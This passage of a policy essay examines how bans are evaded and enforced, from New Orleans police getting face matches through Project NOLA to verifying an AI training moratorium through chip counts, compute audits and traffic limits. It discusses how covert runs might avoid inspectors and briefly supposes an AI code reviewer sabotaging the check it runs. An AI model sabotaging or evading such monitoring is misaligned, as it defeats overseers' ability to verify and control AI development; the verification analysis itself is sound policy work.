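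Some officials had expected this. When Pittsburgh's council passed a ban in 2020, one of its members, Ricky Burgess, said that the city's police were already using face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and that the council had no control over it. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), published three years before MacMillan's article, drew on an examination of 17 bans.

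### New Orleans, 2020 to 2026

The fullest record comes from New Orleans, where the city denied for years that its police used face recognition. It repeated the denial in early November 2020, in response to a public records request from the Louisiana branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The Lens, a local news site, then revealed that detectives were getting searches through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. When the ACLU repeated its request, the city called it too burdensome but released dozens of pages of emails, including detectives' requests to the state. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*, the council voted 6 to 1 for a ban a month after the revelation. Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, said he hadn't known his department had access to the technology.

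The blanket ban lasted less than two years. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request face searches when they investigate violent crimes, as Police Magazine (2022) reported. It added safeguards in August but dropped the main one, a judge's approval before each request. Criminal court judges had objected that they needed to understand the technology better first, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The remaining rules required police to send a still image to a state fusion centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The department also had to report its searches to the council.

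Officers soon had a faster method. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs about 5,000 cameras on private buildings in New Orleans. By early 2023 it had equipped some of them, eventually about 200, to compare every passing face with a watch list. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (19 May 2025) revealed the arrangement after it had run for two years.

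Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its face recognition cameras had played a part in at least 34 arrests. Nobody can verify that figure, because the city does not track such arrests and the group does not publish a full list. The Post's reporters confirmed dozens of these arrests, including those of at least four people whom prosecutors charged only with nonviolent crimes. The police department left all of these arrests out of its mandatory reports to the council. It did report the searches it had sent to Baton Rouge, but only one of those had helped lead to an arrest since October 2022. A council member who relied on the reports would have concluded that the police hardly used face recognition.

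The reporters worked from police reports, court records, emails they obtained through records requests, and Project NOLA's own Facebook posts. In one case, involving a stolen phone, the detective's report mentioned Lagarde's help in identifying the thief but omitted the face recognition and the automatic alert that led officers to the thief. Project NOLA described both on Facebook. In NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Lagarde maintains that he was open about the technology from the start. So part of the evidence had been public for some time before anyone compared it with the ordinance.

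The current superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, stopped the alerts in early April 2025, six weeks before the article appeared. She said a captain had identified them as a possible problem during a review. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) links the pause to legal and privacy questions from the Post, which had begun requesting records in February. Both accounts could be true, since a records request can prompt a review.

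The pause left much of the arrangement in place. Alerts still reached Project NOLA's staff, who passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. Lagarde told NPR in December that he still sent the city's police "unsolicited" tips. He also kept supplying matches to the state police and to federal agencies, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). A proposed ordinance would have given the police wider powers, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025.

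City police may have become more careful for a time. Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy* reports Project NOLA's claim that police requests for video fell by nearly 80 percent after May, when supervisors allegedly warned officers that they could face discipline. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that the group cut off the department's remote access to its cameras in the autumn and later restored it without the live face alerts.

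In November 2025, seven months into the pause, officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to locate. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) includes emails showing this, which the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests. Stanley, an ACLU analyst, presumes the practice continued after November but concedes he has no proof. Wollenweber says he has received no records from later months.

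Wollenweber also filed a complaint against the officers, which the police department dismissed, saying that sending photographs to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. The city's district attorney, Jason Williams, had taken a similar view when the story broke, comparing Lagarde's tips to those of a neighbour who looks out of her window and sees a crime. The comparison fits poorly with the many cases in which detectives approached Lagarde first. Still, given this dispute, people could disagree about whether officers had broken the rule even if everything the officers did were disclosed.

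### Wrongful arrests, audits and a direct question

Someone arrested by mistake has a strong reason to find out why. By May 2025, reporters knew of at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested because of face recognition. Three were in Detroit, which limits the technology but does not ban it. All three sued the city, and a 2024 settlement led to tighter rules. Police there ran 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

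Lawsuits of this kind reveal errors, but a forbidden search that identifies the right person leaves no wrongly arrested person to sue. As the software improves, fewer violations will come to light this way. That may not matter much for a rule meant to prevent mistakes, since the undetected searches are the accurate ones, but it will matter more for a rule meant to protect people's anonymity in public.

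In Milwaukee, one question at a public meeting was enough to establish that the police were still using face recognition. Krissie Fung, a member of the city's Fire and Police Commission, asked it on 5 February 2026, and an inspector answered that the police used the technology as needed. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) reports that another commissioner said she had not known, and that the department had no internal procedures for such searches. The department announced a voluntary moratorium the next day. The police had not broken any ban, which may explain why the inspector answered so readily.

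Computer logs offer a more systematic check if somebody reads them. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the city's police audited their licence plate database in May 2026 and found 299 searches that the regional fusion centre had run over about a year for federal or out-of-state agencies. The police could find these searches because they were run on the department's own database. But when an Austin officer asks Leander for a face search, the log is in Leander, not Austin. Logs can also be nearly empty. *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026), an opinion piece in The Lens by the campaigner Bruce Reilly, accuses the city's police of recording barely any information about most of their drone flights, in breach of their own policy.

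### The physical traces of a training run

The developer of a frontier model leaves traces of a different kind. It has to buy chips, put them in a building, supply them with power and carry away the heat. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the number of chips:

chips needed = training compute / (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a run achieves only a share of their rated speed, called utilisation. An Nvidia H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 percent utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip. A hundred-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 145,000 such chips, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, needs about 290.

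An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Other server parts, networking and cooling can roughly double that, so the table below uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip. It uses a cost of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the figure Scher and colleagues give for 2025.

| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 200 megawatts | $4.5 billion |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 400 kilowatts | $9 million |
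| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 4 kilowatts | $90,000 |

The 145,000 chips are of the same order of magnitude as Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A project of that size needs a power supply comparable to a small city's, and the chip maker, electricity company, builders and lenders would all know that something large was under way. The run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only a small part of an existing data centre. The smallest run in the table draws less power than many home electric-car chargers.

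A developer willing to wait needs fewer chips, because the calculation multiplies chips by time. Over a full year, the largest run would take about 40,000 chips. That is still a very large purchase, but at the lower limit a longer schedule makes a run significantly harder for an inspector to notice.

Forbidden training is therefore harder to detect when the rule sets a lower limit. A halt on runs at the scale of today's frontier models would be fairly easy to monitor from outside. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would need to locate a few hundred chips among the millions in lawful use.

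Better algorithms make violations harder to detect each year. The two larger runs in the table differ by a factor of 500. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a run the size of the smaller one could match today's larger one in about 5.7 years. At a sixfold gain, it would take 3.5 years. A developer could then use 290 chips to build a model as capable as one that takes 145,000 chips today. At the threefold rate, about 5,400 chips would be enough after three years.

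These periods are based on research continuing at its recent pace. A moratorium that covered research might slow that pace if somebody could enforce that part.

### Counting chips and checking their work

Power lines and cooling equipment can reveal a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors have much the same problem as a pedestrian under a camera, who can see the equipment but not what its software is doing.

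*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the most detailed survey of how a violation might be detected. It assumes that the likely cheats are governments with ample money and skilled security services. Scher and Thiergart both worked at MIRI, which favours a halt, so their admissions about what cannot yet be done deserve particular weight.

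Anyone checking for violations would start by finding the chips, preferably by tracking them from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and a hidden data centre may be hard to spot, especially if developers split a training run across many sites.

In the simplest version of a chip count, a government declares its chips, inspectors visit and count them, and security cameras record whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately if they let inspectors in. The alternative is to verify a chip's location remotely. The chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, the response times limit how far the chip can be from each server. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key. If an owner extracted the key, they could use another device to impersonate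 the chip, so this method needs chips that are better protected against tampering than existing ones.

Next, inspectors have to find out what the chips did. A data centre would keep a register of all its jobs. The inspectors could choose some, rerun parts of them and compare the results with the register. They would do so in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak commercial or military secrets, and no such place exists yet.

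The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips of the kind above. In 100 days they supply 24 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 700,000 of these, or 2.9 percent, so inspectors would have to account for more than 97 percent of the chip-hours to rule out one such run. They could rule out a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without checking the register, because it would take more than 14 times the chip-hours available in that time. A complete audit of one site would not rule out a run divided among several, so somebody would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across all of them.

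Other checks rely on people. Inspectors can interview engineers and officials, and governments can protect and reward employees who report a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of rule, and both have long been used in other fields. A large project also involves more people who could report it. Most of the Austin searches depended on one officer in Leander and the colleagues who wrote to him, while a covert frontier training run would involve researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers.

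Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed would need years of research and development. They think physical inspection can often substitute for the missing technology, but governments would have to admit foreigners to some of their most sensitive buildings. They conclude that verifying many agreements is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments want it badly enough.

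### Telling training from inference

If a moratorium bans training but allows inference, inspectors need a way to tell the two apart. Both run on the same chips and use much of the same arithmetic. Inspectors could look for differences in power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if the operator is a government trying to deceive them. Brief access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could then learn what each kind of work looks like on that equipment.

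A more promising method uses the traffic between chips. When many chips train a model together, they must keep exchanging adjustments to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange comes to 200 gigabytes. Answering questions requires far less traffic. A group of chips producing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes each, would send out 0.4 megabytes per second. These figures are illustrative, but the difference is so large that an inspector could restrict the group's connection to the outside enough to hinder training with other chips, and still leave enough capacity for answering questions.

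Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't need to see anyone's code.

The restriction prevents groups from working together efficiently, but a single group could still train a model. By the calculation above, 128 chips could perform about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days and would reach 10²⁴ in about 226 days. The method therefore suits a moratorium on frontier-scale runs better than one with a limit as low as MIRI's, which would need a further check on each group. The method would also be less effective if researchers found ways to train with much less communication, which is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research on decentralised training.

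Post-training blurs the distinction further. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the computing time. Inspectors who saw mostly inference might be watching a developer serve customers or train a stronger model.

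A more intrusive solution is a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip may contact. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until such devices exist, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the data centres.

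### Checking limits on research

A ban on research is the hardest kind to verify, because much research leaves few physical traces. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the speeds assumed above, eight chips do that much work in under four days. Many companies and university departments own eight such chips, and Scher calls the quantity "effectively undetectable".

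He sees some hope of detecting teams once they move beyond small experiments. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A team that wants to know whether its idea advances the frontier therefore eventually has to test it on more chips, which makes the team easier to find. This helps inspectors catch a team that wants to build a frontier model in secret. It helps less with academics who publish a promising idea and leave the large test to somebody else, although publication would at least reveal who they were.

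Scher lists 28 measures that governments could use, and the most suitable ones depend on whether a government knows about the research group. For secret projects, he ranks whistleblowers first. He suggests following the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial misconduct between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. He ranks interviews, international search warrants and sting operations lower. He also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

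Established laboratories would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring from within. Their computers could run an AI reviewer that reads all new code and reports only whether it contains forbidden research, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Somebody would still have to confirm that the reviewer saw all the code and could not be tricked, and the reviewer might sabotage the check. Scher also suggests full-time auditors, monitoring software on employees' devices, and regular statements from several employees that no forbidden work is under way. Inspectors could also test a laboratory's models, since an unexplained improvement may be a sign of hidden research.

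He acknowledges that some of these measures aren't ready and that others might prove undesirable. They would also conflict with the aim of some use bans. San Francisco's supervisors restricted face recognition to protect people from surveillance, but enforcing a research ban with these measures would place thousands of researchers under surveillance, including many who had no intention of breaking the ban.

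AI models may come to do most AI research themselves, which would change what inspectors have to look for. A model is easier to copy and harder to find than a human expert, especially if it is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, but constant monitoring of a model raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant monitoring of a person. If inspectors could keep such models inside a few guarded data centres, they might be able to read everything the models did. They would have no comparable way to watch a model that somebody had copied elsewhere.

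A law can deter researchers even if inspectors miss many violations. Companies obey most laws without being inspected, investors avoid illegal projects, and few scientists want to risk prison for work they cannot publish. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If efficiency then improved a tenth as fast, the 500-fold gap would take 57 years to close instead of 5.7. But progress might not slow in proportion to effort, because the few who carried on might be the most capable, and a single discovery could equal several years of ordinary improvement.

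Discovering a violation late would also do more damage to a ban on research than it did in New Orleans. Kirkpatrick could switch off the alerts to officers' phones two years after they began. But if inspectors learned two years late that a secret team had found a way to train models with much less computing power, the method might already have spread. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller groups of chips everywhere, with less time to respond to any they found.

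## What can be done to those who break the rule?

Discovering a violation achieves little unless someone has authority over the violator, can impose a serious penalty, and can act in time to prevent further harm. Authority is often the weakest of the three. Regulators in four EU countries have fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, a total of about €96 million, and there is no sign that it has paid any of it.

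### Lawsuits, evidence and fines

San Francisco's ordinance relies partly on residents to enforce it. Someone who believes a department has broken it can notify the city in writing. If the department doesn't correct the violation within 30 days, that person can ask a court to order the department to stop. But such an order does little about a search that took a few minutes and ended a year ago.

Portland's ordinance on private businesses gives people a stronger reason to sue. Anyone injured by a material violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 for each day it lasted, whichever is greater. A shop that scanned faces for 30 days could owe an injured customer $30,000, even if the customer lost much less.

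Courts can also remove the benefit of a forbidden search by refusing to hear the evidence it produced. Somerville, Massachusetts, included such a rule in its 2019 ban on face recognition by city departments, but the rule covers only proceedings under the city's jurisdiction, and state courts try crimes. The federal constitution probably doesn't exclude the evidence from those trials either. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the US Supreme Court allowed evidence from an arrest that state law had forbidden, because the arrest did not violate the Fourth Amendment. By the same reasoning, a breach of a city ordinance would not by itself keep a face match out of court. A state legislature could pass a law excluding such evidence.

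Somerville can also retrain, suspend or fire employees who break its ban. Discipline depends on superiors accepting that a violation took place, and in New Orleans the police department dismissed the complaint against its officers.

Regulators have more power over companies. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after its software had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC could do this without a law banning face recognition because it already had authority over unfair business practices.

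In the EU, a company that breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €3.5 billion.

The first prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and the fines in August 2025, but no authority appears to have fined anyone for a prohibited practice by early December 2026. As late as October 2026, Euronews ran the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. The lack of fines could mean that companies are complying, or that national authorities are slow to act.

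A newer prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It carries the same maximum fines. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the same day, the European Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. Regulators can act against the shops that distribute an app even if they can't reach its anonymous maker.

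### Clearview AI

Clearview copies photographs of faces from the internet, converts each face into a numerical template and sells searches of the collection to police. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority said the collection held more than 30 billion photographs. The European fines are based on data protection law, which is older than the AI Act. The Act now also forbids using AI to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet.

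| Country | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for failing to comply with the 2022 decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

Several of these authorities also ordered Clearview to delete the data of people in their countries. The company says EU data protection law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. A French regulator cannot take money from an American bank account without an American court's help, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties.

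Only the British fine led to a long court case. In October 2023 a tribunal overturned it because Clearview's customers were law enforcement and security bodies outside the United Kingdom. In October 2025, nearly three and a half years after the fine, a higher tribunal reversed that ruling, decided that the British regulator had jurisdiction, and sent the case back for a decision on the merits.

The Dutch authority said it was considering whether to hold Clearview's directors personally liable. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in October 2025. Managers who want to travel to Europe would find an arrest warrant harder to ignore than a fine.

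Regulators have found it easier to penalize Clearview's customers than Clearview itself. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the company's app. American residents have also had more success against the company than European regulators have. An Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent, and in 2022 Clearview settled one such case by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025, a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in the database a 23 percent stake, then worth about $52 million, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment.

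### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In Hungary, the government itself authorised the disputed use of face recognition. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament banned assemblies that breach the country's child protection law, a measure aimed at the Budapest Pride march. It also extended police use of face recognition to petty offences, including attending a banned assembly. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

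Rights groups argued that the law broke the EU's ban on live identification, which has exceptions for serious crimes. The government could answer that the ban would not apply because police would compare photographs after the event. The courts would have to decide how much delay makes a search no longer "real-time".

The Commission said it was examining the law, but it had not opened a case over face recognition by the march on 28 June 2025. The prohibition already applied, but the AI Act's fines did not start until 2 August. Even now, each member state decides whether and to what extent to fine its own public authorities, so a government can exempt its police from fines.

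The Commission can take a member state to the EU Court of Justice, but this is slow. It referred Hungary's child protection law to the court in 2022, and the judges had still not ruled when the march began. Hungarian courts could act sooner, since they have to disregard national law that conflicts with an EU regulation, but somebody has to bring a case first.

More than 100,000 people marched anyway, and in July the police said they would take no action against participants. The size of the crowd probably influenced this decision more than any regulator did. If the police had identified and fined people, a court could later have ordered the fines repaid, but the state would still have learned who they were.

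### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Neither the EU nor the United States has a law that halts the training of AI models, but the EU comes closer to having a regulator that could enforce one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

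The Commission's AI Office first used its powers on 29 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about the security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, though the Commission did not name them. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

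These powers affect the market more than training. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, even if training is still under way, but it does not need permission to continue. The Commission could keep the finished model off the European market, but the developer would still have it. The Act's recitals exempt some models that companies use only internally, but not models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It is less clear whether the Commission could act against a laboratory in California that never released such a model and used it only to build a successor, because the Act's duties fall on developers who place models on the EU market.

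The fines are also small compared with what a frontier developer spends. The largest training run in the earlier table would need chips costing about $4.5 billion. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of at most $1.5 billion, a third of the cost of those chips. Losing European customers could cost it much more, but that threat would not deter a military laboratory or a company that meant to keep the model for itself.

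### Promises and proposed powers in the United States

American regulators have less authority over frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not let the state stop a training run. A federal executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

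Mandatory testing would not necessarily stop a developer from releasing a model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in June 2026, criticised a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the centre had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release.

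On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a signatory to court for breaking it, although the company might lose the administration's goodwill. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

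In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a federal power to stop or discourage companies from deploying models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed stronger powers than his company had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted Congress to slow it by law. His plan includes "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This would allow intervention at the training stage, before a model is ready to deploy.

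Under the new plan, government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei considered a limit on the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, but preferred capability thresholds set by a regulator. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later models, and the regulator could extend that period.

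A regulator that wants to block training because of a model's capabilities has to predict those capabilities or test the partly trained model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. The problem is worst near a threshold, where a small error in the prediction can change whether the company may proceed.

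Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked the essay but questioned whether Anthropic would support such a law. He said the only federal bill the company had backed, a draft from October, would have restricted the government's power to block models except when they posed an imminent catastrophic harm. He added that he would change his mind if Anthropic put its resources behind a stronger bill.

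OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal hours after Amodei's. They wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). UA.News notes that they did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

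Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for the harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. Suppose a company of that value took a 1 percent risk of causing $13 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $130 billion, but the company could expect to pay at most $13 billion. Mowshowitz also doubts that audits and risk reports would have "teeth", since a company could satisfy the wording of the law while ignoring its purpose.

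A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September contains the harshest penalties. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, or try to, and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forcing a company to dissolve. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, because dissolving a company does not delete its models.

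The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that someone can easily modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A developer might learn only after training that its model met that definition, which would make a long prison sentence harder to justify. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

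### Whether American courts would allow a training moratorium

Companies could challenge a training moratorium in court. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the open letter of March 2023, called such a moratorium "legally dubious". No federal or state body had clear authority to impose one. The FTC is supposed to protect competition, and a moratorium would make competitors stop and restart together. Congress's power over interstate commerce is broad but has limits.

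Brookings also raises the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. A company that has lawfully assembled a dataset may have a constitutional right to train a model on it. Brookings concedes that no court has tested this argument.

Congress could pass a law that supplies the missing authority, as the Sanders and Casar bill would. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid patients to grow marijuana at home for their own use, because doing so could affect the national market. A training run on billions of dollars' worth of chips has a much more obvious connection to commerce.

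The argument about speech is more difficult. American courts treat software as speech, but they allow some limits on what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that broke the encryption on DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than its message. The same reasoning could support a limit on training compute, since the limit would apply regardless of what the data contained. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would be harder to defend, especially if they stopped scientists from publishing ideas. Neither court case was about training AI, so the outcome is uncertain.

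Brookings expected the government to rely on companies' own reports because it lacked the staff and equipment to check compliance. Brookings also thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. This is a stronger objection to a ban on small experiments than to a ban on frontier training runs, which are harder to hide because they need a great many chips.

A lawsuit could weaken a moratorium even if the government eventually won. Judges can suspend a rule while they consider whether it is lawful. If a frontier training run takes a hundred days, a four-month suspension would give a company time to finish one.

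### Sanctions, chips and force

No court could impose a treaty on the United States or China. MIRI's draft treaty would make those two countries the first members of the governing council. Scher and colleagues expect their influence to bring in most other states. They also propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused to join could face economic sanctions, visa bans for their citizens, and export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them.

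Economic sanctions make a violation more expensive but do not physically prevent it. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may accept several years of lost trade. Cutting off its supply of chips limits what it can do only gradually, because it keeps the chips it already has. By the earlier calculation, a state with 40,000 H100s could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a year without buying another chip. Export controls therefore work best if they begin before a state has accumulated a large stock of chips.

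The governing council would find it much harder to discipline its own leading members. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the other could impose sanctions or resume its own development. The threat to resume might deter both governments, but carrying it out would restart the race that the treaty was meant to end.

Scher and colleagues also propose that the treaty's members "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if needed, a word that could cover anything from sabotage to a military attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was more explicit in *Time* in March 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also discusses attacks on rivals' AI projects that escalate from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data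 centres.

An attack could start a war, because the country under attack might not know that the attacker intends to destroy only one building. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky accepted some risk of a nuclear exchange in order to stop large training runs, because he regards superintelligence as almost certain to kill everyone. Someone who puts that danger at 1 percent, or thinks a treaty could reduce it only slightly, would have much less reason to accept the risk of nuclear war.

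Timing makes the decision harder. An early attack could destroy the chips before the model is finished, but the evidence would be weaker, and the building might hold only a lawful weather model. Waiting for proof would give the other side time to finish the model and copy it somewhere else.

### Stopping a use and undoing a model

A city can end a forbidden use of face recognition in a day by switching off the software, but that does not undo earlier harm, such as the time someone spent wrongly jailed. A list of people who attended a demonstration can also remain after the cameras that produced it are gone, and a regulator who orders the police to delete the list may not find every copy.

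A trained model lasts in the same way, but it can also do new work. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Training it might have taken months and billions of dollars, but whoever has the copy needs only enough chips to run it.

Regulators have made companies delete models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed from its users' pictures. Such an order can work when the company wants to stay in business and has little to gain from hiding a copy. But a government that had broken a treaty to obtain a powerful model would have good reason to hide a copy, and inspectors could not prove that none existed.

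Enforcement against forbidden development has to happen mostly before or during training. A regulator could require approval before each training run, and inspectors inside a data centre could have the power shut off as soon as they found an unapproved one. If they noticed a hundred-day run on day 30, they would have 70 days to stop it. France's data protection authority took almost 11 months to go from its formal notice to its first fine against Clearview, which is enough time for a developer to complete three such runs.

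The inspectors would also have to secure the model files. Developers save partly trained models at regular intervals in case a computer fails, and someone with one of these copies could continue the training elsewhere.

Acting early means sometimes stopping people who have done nothing wrong. If chips costing $4.5 billion last four years, each idle day wastes about $3 million, so a mistaken 30-day shutdown would cost the developer more than $90 million. A legislature could reduce that cost by requiring inspectors to justify a shutdown to a judge within a few days, and by compensating developers for mistaken shutdowns.

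## What does it cost to comply while others do not?

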